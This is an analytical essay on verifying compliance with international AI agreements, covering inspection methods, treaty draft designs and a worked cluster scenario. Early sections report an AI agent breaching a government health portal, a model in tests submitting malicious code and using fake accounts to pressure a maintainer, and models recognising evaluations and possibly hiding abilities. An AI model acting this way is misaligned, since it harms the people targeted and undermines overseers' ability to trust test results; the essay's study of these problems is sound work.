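In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that can take actions such as visiting websites and running programs. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but between rivals a breach like this could easily look like espionage.

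The portal's logs might show what the intruder did and which machine it came from, though a hacker can route an attack through someone else's computers. The developer holds better evidence, including the agent's instructions, the record of its actions and any reasoning it wrote down. That reasoning may be incomplete. In recent British tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps, even though the problems would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes.

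An expert could probably tell from those records whether the agent did it and whether anyone had told it to. Whether the American government is responsible is a legal question. A state is not normally responsible for what its companies do, but it may be if it directed the conduct or failed to take reasonable care to prevent it.

Another incident shows how much good evidence can establish. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that its Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed.

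The institute and Anthropic, two capable investigators on good terms, each investigated and published their findings on the same day. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed on why newer models had behaved better. The possible reasons were better training and the models' detection of the tests.

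Responsibility would also have been hard to assign. An American company built the model. A British government body ran it with internet access deliberately switched on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. If the maintainer had lived in China, Beijing could have made a case against either government.

### Tests that models recognise

An agreement might require developers to show that a model lacks some dangerous ability before releasing it. The obvious evidence is a test, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

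A model can suspect that it is being tested without cheating on the test. Anthropic's audits of the same model linked this awareness to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company said little about whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Asking the model is little help. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

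A neutral expert should therefore give more weight to a test that finds the forbidden ability than to one that doesn't. A model that shows the ability has it, but a model that doesn't show it may either lack the ability or have recognised the test and hidden it, which becomes more likely as models improve. Apollo Research (2026) makes a similar point about models that behave well under evaluation and differently after release. An expert could gain some confidence in a negative result by examining the model's internal workings or retraining it to draw out what it can do, but both require much deeper access than asking it questions.

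### How much an alarm proves

Each type of evidence can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a state is cheating. A monitoring method detects 90% of cheating but also raises an alarm in 5% of honest cases. The table shows the results for 20,000 such cases.

| | Cheating | Honest | Share cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 400 | 19,600 | 2% |
| Cases with one alarm | 360 | 980 | 360 of 1,340, or about 27% |
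| Cases with a second, independent alarm | 324 | 49 | 324 of 373, or about 87% |

After one alarm from a fairly good method, the state is still probably innocent, because honest cases are so much more common that 5% of them outnumber 90% of the dishonest ones. The odds of cheating start at 1 to 49, and each alarm multiplies them by 18, because an alarm is 18 times as likely in a dishonest case as in an honest one (90% ÷ 5%). One alarm brings the odds to 18 to 49, and two bring them to 324 to 49.

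The second step depends on the alarms being independent. If two intelligence agencies rely on the same informant, the second report adds nothing and the chance of cheating stays at 27%. If the second method repeats even half of the first one's false alarms, 490 honest cases remain flagged instead of 49, and the chance of cheating is only about 40%. The overlap can be hard to spot, because a satellite and an electricity meter are separate instruments but the same cryptocurrency mine could cause a false alarm in both.

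An expert has to know where each alarm came from, but accusers often refuse to say, as the United States did over Russia's 9M729 missile. The detection rate is also less stable than it looks, because a cheat who knows the method will choose the violation it is least likely to detect.

The starting figure is a matter of judgment, and rivals will judge it differently. If the accuser began by thinking there was a 20% chance of cheating and a neutral began at 2%, the accuser would be at 82% after the first alarm and the neutral at 27%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same alarm. A second independent alarm would bring them much closer, to 99% and 87%.

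### Checking facts without taking secrets

Inspectors who could read a developer's weights, code and data could answer most of these questions, but each government would suspect them of passing copies to the other government. There are three main ways to avoid this suspicion.

The simplest option is escorted access, in which the host covers anything unrelated to the complaint, as in a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. Inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and check the power meters, but they would learn very little about what the chips had computed.

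To check a training run, the parties could use a small computing facility that they control jointly. During training, the developer would save copies of the weights at regular intervals and give the neutral a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy but does not reveal its contents. The neutral would later pick some intervals at random. The developer would bring the weights, code and data for those intervals to the facility, whose computers would rerun that part of the training and compare the result with the next saved copy. Both sides would then watch the storage devices being wiped or destroyed.

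The neutral would not need to repeat the whole run. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 50 at random would find at least one falsified interval about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). The neutral would then work out how much computing could have gone unreported. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example have 57.6 million chip-hours in 120 days. If the checks account for 95% of them, the remaining 2.88 million could have performed only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, far below a limit of 10^26.

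Nobody has yet made this reliable against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to recognise code and data designed to fool the repeat run. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

The third approach is equipment that examines the secret material itself and reports only yes or no. Nuclear scientists have built prototypes that check whether an object is a warhead without revealing its design. For AI, a secure processor beside a chip could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the job the developer declared. Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", a protected area that could run only code both sides had approved while hiding the data from them.

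Each government would worry that the other had built a back door into the device. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so China would have more reason to distrust features built into them. Repeated answers can also leak secrets. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can narrow a number to one of 1,024 ranges, enough to reveal a model's perplexity quite precisely. The parties should therefore agree in advance on which questions the neutral can ask and how many times.

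The host may also want to read the report before publication. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, accepted this when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the company could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. An accused government with that power could suppress a finding, so it would be safer to let the host remove technical details but not the conclusion.

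### What inspectors could use now

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Ready by late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites and their electricity supply | Cannot identify the work | Yes |
| Chip records | Where chips should be | Smuggling and older sales | In part |
| Counts and cameras on site | Which chips are there and whether they leave | Only covers known sites | Yes, with access |
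| Sensors and network taps on site | Whether activity fits the declared work | A cheat may disguise the work | No |
| Training logs | The size and timing of a run | The developer writes them | As records, but hard to confirm |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Purpose and hidden projects | Lies, grudges and fear | Yes |
| Model tests | Dangerous abilities, when the model shows them | Models recognise tests | Yes, but a pass is weak evidence |

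Inspectors could start counting chips, installing cameras and interviewing staff as soon as governments let them in, but they would have to rely on the developer's account of most of what the chips had computed. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of the methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed many unsolved problems.

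One of the more practical ideas is for inspectors to restrict the connections into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that it could serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. This would work because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out relatively little. Inspectors would not have to read the computation. Scher and Thiergart think the restriction would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to check that nobody had added a cable.

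Companies may give outsiders more practice at this work before governments do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. A rival government would not accept their word on treaty compliance, because the company would have invited them, but they could learn which records outsiders need and which information can stay secret.

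## Proposed bodies for AI disputes

Somebody must have the power to send inspectors into a suspected data centre to count its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan for this, in the form of a full agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's.

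The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. States would also have to declare any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit. Failing to declare such a group would violate the agreement whatever the chips were doing, so an inspector could establish a breach by counting chips. When counting FLOP in different number formats, developers would use the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

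### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates monitoring.

Any party could complain about another's conduct, even if the situation was only ambiguous. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and 5 days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the complainant could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Until then, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each party would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

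The council would need consensus to approve an inspection, and the draft does not bar an accused member from voting. The United States or China could therefore block any inspection of its own sites. The civil aviation council excludes the parties to a dispute from the vote, but the same rule here would leave nobody to vote in a dispute between the two founding members.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the council on the IAEA's Board of Governors and the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Board decides by majority, and an inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. Under the draft, an inspection would go ahead only if the council agreed by consensus. Finding a violation would presumably also need consensus, since the draft requires it for all "proactive" decisions.

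At declared sites, a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could not start until both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility had approved it in writing. A government that declared its chips would need its rival's permission to use them for anything substantial, while a government with a hidden site could refuse to let anyone inspect it. This seems backwards if the main fear is secret cheating.

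The drafters would probably reply that neither power would rely on the council for its security. Each would keep its own intelligence effort, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. That is realistic, but it makes the council a joint commission for disputes between its two founding members. For every other country, the two great powers would be the judges. The council could invite other states to join its debates but not to vote.

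### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same wording and the same deadlines. Its writers say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. The main difference is in Article III, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15 states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the full membership would elect the other ten by region.

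A majority of the council, or eight votes, could approve a challenge inspection. The accused party could vote against it but not veto it. The IAEA's Board used a similar rule to find Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes out of 35, and the council's rule would probably draw the same complaints that votes follow alliances.

The book's draft still lets the accused obstruct an inspection, because both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved people, which would help if governments had filled them in advance, but the draft does not say what happens if the accused rejects everyone. The MIRI draft has the same gap. The Hague rules of 1907 dealt with a similar problem by letting a third state choose.

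The agency would also keep details of declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas under the MIRI draft the US and Chinese governments would receive them. Companies would probably prefer the agency's rule, but the two governments might not, because each would have to trust an outside organisation's judgment about the other's training runs.

### Consultation, automatic triggers and a British compact

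Godek and Elmgren propose a much more modest body, a US-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information on risks and domestic rules, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. None of these functions involves ruling on complaints, but a shared definition of an incident would fill one of the main gaps in what the two governments agreed in September 2026.

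Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new multilateral organisation modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate. They want a monitoring network to collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and any data that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the data could automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that verification should not depend on an accusation, because governments tend not to accuse a state with a powerful protector.

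This would address the political difficulty of accusing another government, but the body would need a very low false alarm rate. If the network checked 500 data centres in one country every month with a false alarm rate of 1%, it would trigger 5 unnecessary inspections a month, or 60 a year, three times the limit in the two treaty drafts. The accused government may also control the power data. And because a trigger only starts the procedure, the agreement would still have to say who can enforce access. The researchers leave the calibration of triggers and the rules on access for later work.

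Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The independent checks would apply to companies, and none of the four aims gives one state a way to complain about another.

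### Treaty-following agents and their interpreters

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build their AI agents to obey instructions except where an action would break a chosen treaty. An agent told to attack another country's power grid, for example, would refuse if the treaty prohibited it. The article concedes that present agents are too unreliable for this.

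Such an agent has to decide what the treaty means before it acts. It could apply the ordinary rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which are based on the usual meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. It would also have to consider how governments had applied the treaty, and a government could try to corrupt that record. The article cites a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 items a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time.

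Where a treaty has two defensible readings, a government would want its AI agents to choose the one that suits it, as its lawyers do. Two governments could then deploy agents that both follow the treaty and still clash.

The article's other option is a special tribunal whose rulings all the agents would follow. The judges could consider hypothetical cases in advance as well as real violations, which would help agents that make thousands of decisions a day. Governments would still need to verify that a rival's agents were following the treaty, and that could also be the subject of a complaint. The treaty could also declare each state responsible for agents operating from its territory. That would answer the legal question left open by incidents such as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, though governments might hesitate to accept responsibility for every agent a private company runs.

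### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Members | Trigger | Fact-finder | Voting rule | Time limits | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft | United States and China at first | A party's request or the technical body's analysis | Inspectors whom both sides approve, plus national intelligence | Consensus | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain, 24 hours for access | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, force |
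| Book's draft | 15 states | A party's request or the agency's analysis | Agency inspectors whom both sides approve | Majority | Same as the MIRI draft | Same as the MIRI draft |
| AI Risk and Incident Dialogue | United States and China | An incident or a regular meeting | Joint review | None, since it only consults | For the two governments to agree | Consultation |
| Uppsala organisation | Many states | An anomaly, a state's request or a routine visit | A permanent inspectorate and monitoring network | Open | Open | Open |
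| Treaty-following agents | Any states that agree, with an optional tribunal | A violation or a hypothetical case | Open | For the treaty to set | Open | Agents follow the tribunal's reading |
| Manchester Compact | The G20 | A developer's incident report | Independent experts, who check developers | None yet | None yet | None yet |

Of the six proposals, only the two treaty drafts set a timetable for answering complaints. The tribunal for treaty-following agents is the only one with a clear role for arbitrators, and none of the six names neutral states as members.

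### Britain as a broker and Chinese participation

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker". Britain has an unusually capable testing institute, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. But Britain is a close American ally and the home of Google DeepMind, so China might accept it as a host for talks but not as a judge. By Kydd's reasoning on biased mediators, Washington could find Britain's warnings more believable because the two are close. Beijing would need to hear such warnings from a country close to it.

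Britain also starts from a weak position in the G20. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation in September. The same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI. If the Chinese government took this view, it would presumably want a real say in how any inspectorate appointed its staff and set its tests.

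In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. He presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI, so it would need a different mandate to judge compliance.

Researchers from China and the West have begun working together on the evidence such a judgment would require. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad aims for AI into specific claims they can check. It divides the methods of checking into those based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and recommends developing methods that both sides trust. Specific claims would be much easier to put to a neutral expert than a general accusation of unsafe development.

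### An undeclared cluster of 20,000 chips

Suppose American satellites find a large, new, undeclared hall in China, and its power lines and cooling suggest that it holds about 20,000 chips. (The procedure would be the same if the roles were reversed.) Assume the chips are H100s and begin a training run on the day the United States complains.

An H100 can perform up to about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 of them would complete about 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The table shows how the complaint would proceed under three designs, and its last column assumes that nobody stops the run. For the council of fifteen, it also assumes that a majority votes for an inspection the day after China's answer is due and that China has already approved enough inspectors.

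| Day | Dialogue | Council of two | Council of fifteen | Computation so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The United States asks about the hall | China has 12 more hours to acknowledge | China has 12 more hours to acknowledge | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 | China may decline to discuss it | China's explanation is due | China's explanation is due | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 30 | Talks, if China agrees | China has vetoed an inspection | Inspectors have counted the chips, and the council can order China to give them up | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
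| 60 | Talks, if China agrees | The United States can impose sanctions, use force or keep asking | China has complied or is openly defying the council | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The run would pass the drafts' limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 35 hours, about an hour before China had to acknowledge the complaint. By day 60 it would reach 41 times the limit. With the council of fifteen, inspectors could be inside on day 7, when the total would be about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost five times the limit but far less than the cluster could do if left alone.

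The American government could try to move faster by requesting an inspection immediately, since neither draft makes it wait for an explanation. But neither draft sets a deadline for the council to vote on the request, so a majority friendly to the state facing inspection could postpone the vote. A rule that the inspection goes ahead unless the council votes against it within, for example, 12 hours would prevent this delay.

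Whether a dispute procedure is fast enough depends on the limit. The same cluster would need about 15 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 146 days to reach 10^26, so a 60-day procedure could be fast enough under a limit of 10^26. Under a limit of 10^24, no realistic procedure could catch this run in time. The drafts therefore depend on finding the hall before the chips are switched on. Their declaration rules are meant to make that possible by covering any cluster above 16 H100s, and this one would be 1,250 times that size. Newer chips would shorten all these times, because each can do the work of several H100s.

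### Freezing a site while the complaint is open

The Indus arbitrators ordered India to stop pouring concrete above certain levels until the neutral expert had ruled. An AI agreement could similarly require the accused party to switch off a suspected cluster until inspectors have visited. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a declared training run that shows worrying abilities, though either council member could veto the order. Neither draft provides for freezing an undeclared site while a complaint is pending.

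A freeze would have a practical advantage over an inspection because outsiders could partly check it from a distance. A hall full of working chips gives off a lot of heat, which a government would struggle to hide from another state's sensors for ten days.

The direct cost would be fairly small. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 20,000 would cost roughly $625 million. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for ten days would waste about $3.4 million. The owner would also lose time and customers, and hospitals or banks might depend on the site. Where they do, restricting the connections between groups of chips would be better than switching the chips off.

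Rivals could abuse a freeze. With 20 inspections a year and ten days for each, an accuser could keep one site frozen for 200 days. The agreement could limit freezes to one per site each year unless there is new evidence, and make the accuser pay if inspectors found nothing. The payment should be modest, because a large one would bring back the reluctance to accuse that has left the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections unused.

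A freeze also has to start before the accused can remove the evidence. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them elsewhere in 11 minutes. Searching vehicles at the gate during the 24 hours before access would not prevent this. Inspectors might find all 20,000 chips but no trace of the model, which would prove that the undeclared cluster existed but not what China had trained on it.

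### Changing the rules

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical convention's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in two years a developer could use a run of 10^24 FLOP to match a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The drafters hope that a ban on research into better algorithms would slow this.

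In both treaty drafts, the head of the technical staff could immediately change a FLOP limit or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. In the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block approval alone. In the book's draft, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could tighten the limits on both great powers. Neither arrangement seems right for a limit that will need regular revision, because the first lets one government keep it out of date and the second could force the states with the most to lose to accept limits they oppose.

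Negotiators could use a default here as well, such as lowering the limit by a fixed factor each year unless the council agreed to keep it. A deadlock would then result in the stricter limit, and governments would at least know the schedule when they signed. Negotiators would also have to specify which limit applies to a run that starts before a reduction and finishes after it, or every reduction would lead to new complaints.

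### Finding inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many people $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than a sixth of the price of the cluster in the example. Governments that host such clusters could afford this, but other international civil servants would surely object to the salaries.

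Neutrality may be harder to secure. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Most work for American or Chinese companies. An inspector who hoped to return to one of those companies would have a reason to treat it leniently, and a ban on returning would deter many people from applying. The body could reduce the problem by using ordinary technicians to count chips and read power meters, and reserving its few specialists to review training code and logs.

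Limiting the people who decide cases to a single term helps keep them independent, but the Uppsala researchers say the chemical organisation's seven-year cap on employment already drives away experienced staff. A sensible compromise would be to set term limits for those who vote on findings but not for inspectors.

### Whether a great power would accept a ruling

The obvious objection to most of these plans is that neither Washington nor Beijing would let outsiders rule on its most important technology, since both have rejected judgments on far less important matters. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* casts doubt on whether the next phase of talks can produce mutual limits on AI development. It also expresses scepticism about the analyst Paul Triolo's more modest proposal for a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines on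 matters such as cyber operations and model theft.

This is a strong argument about the present, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They expect it to appear if leaders come to believe that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to accept inspections, since it would struggle to demand them from its rival while refusing them at home. That reason is weaker for a government that thinks it is ahead, because it has more secrets to lose and may trust its own intelligence services to catch its rival cheating.

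A body could also be useful without the power to bind either state. It could report that a hall contains 20,000 chips and let each government decide what to do. Russia paid for the trawlers at Dogger Bank after a report that did not require it to. The objection therefore applies most to the book's council, which could order a great power to surrender its chips, and least to a commission limited to facts. But even a fact-finding commission needs access, and the MIRI draft lets either of the two powers veto that access.

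### Permission to use force

Article XII of both drafts allows "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The acting state needs "credible evidence" but does not need a finding from the council. It should try sanctions and other measures first, except in an emergency. It must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

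Letting an accuser act on its own evidence could undercut the rest of the procedure, because the accuser would have less reason to wait for inspectors. Accusers also often begin with more suspicion than a neutral would, and a suspected AI data center might turn out to be a cryptocurrency mine. The council would review any strike afterwards, but in the MIRI draft the state that carried it out could presumably block any criticism. Governments that fear a strike would also have reason to spread out and bury their chips, which would make verification harder.

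Scher and colleagues reply that states can already use force when they feel threatened, and that written rules at least restrain them. They chose short deadlines, hoping that governments would wait for a ruling. They may be right about restraint, but a promise not to retaliate is hard to believe between two nuclear powers. The promise also would not bind states outside the agreement, although the draft permits strikes on them too. Scher and colleagues also rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is doubtful because the article refers to self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers would not count a training run as an armed attack.

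The precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. The threat of force worked better against Syria in 2013, when it helped persuade Assad to admit inspectors and give up his whole declared stockpile of chemical weapons.

A better rule would allow force only if the accused had refused access. The accused could then avoid attack by opening the site, and an accuser would have to request an inspection before it could claim the agreement's protection. Between the United States and China, this would work only if the accused could not veto the inspection.
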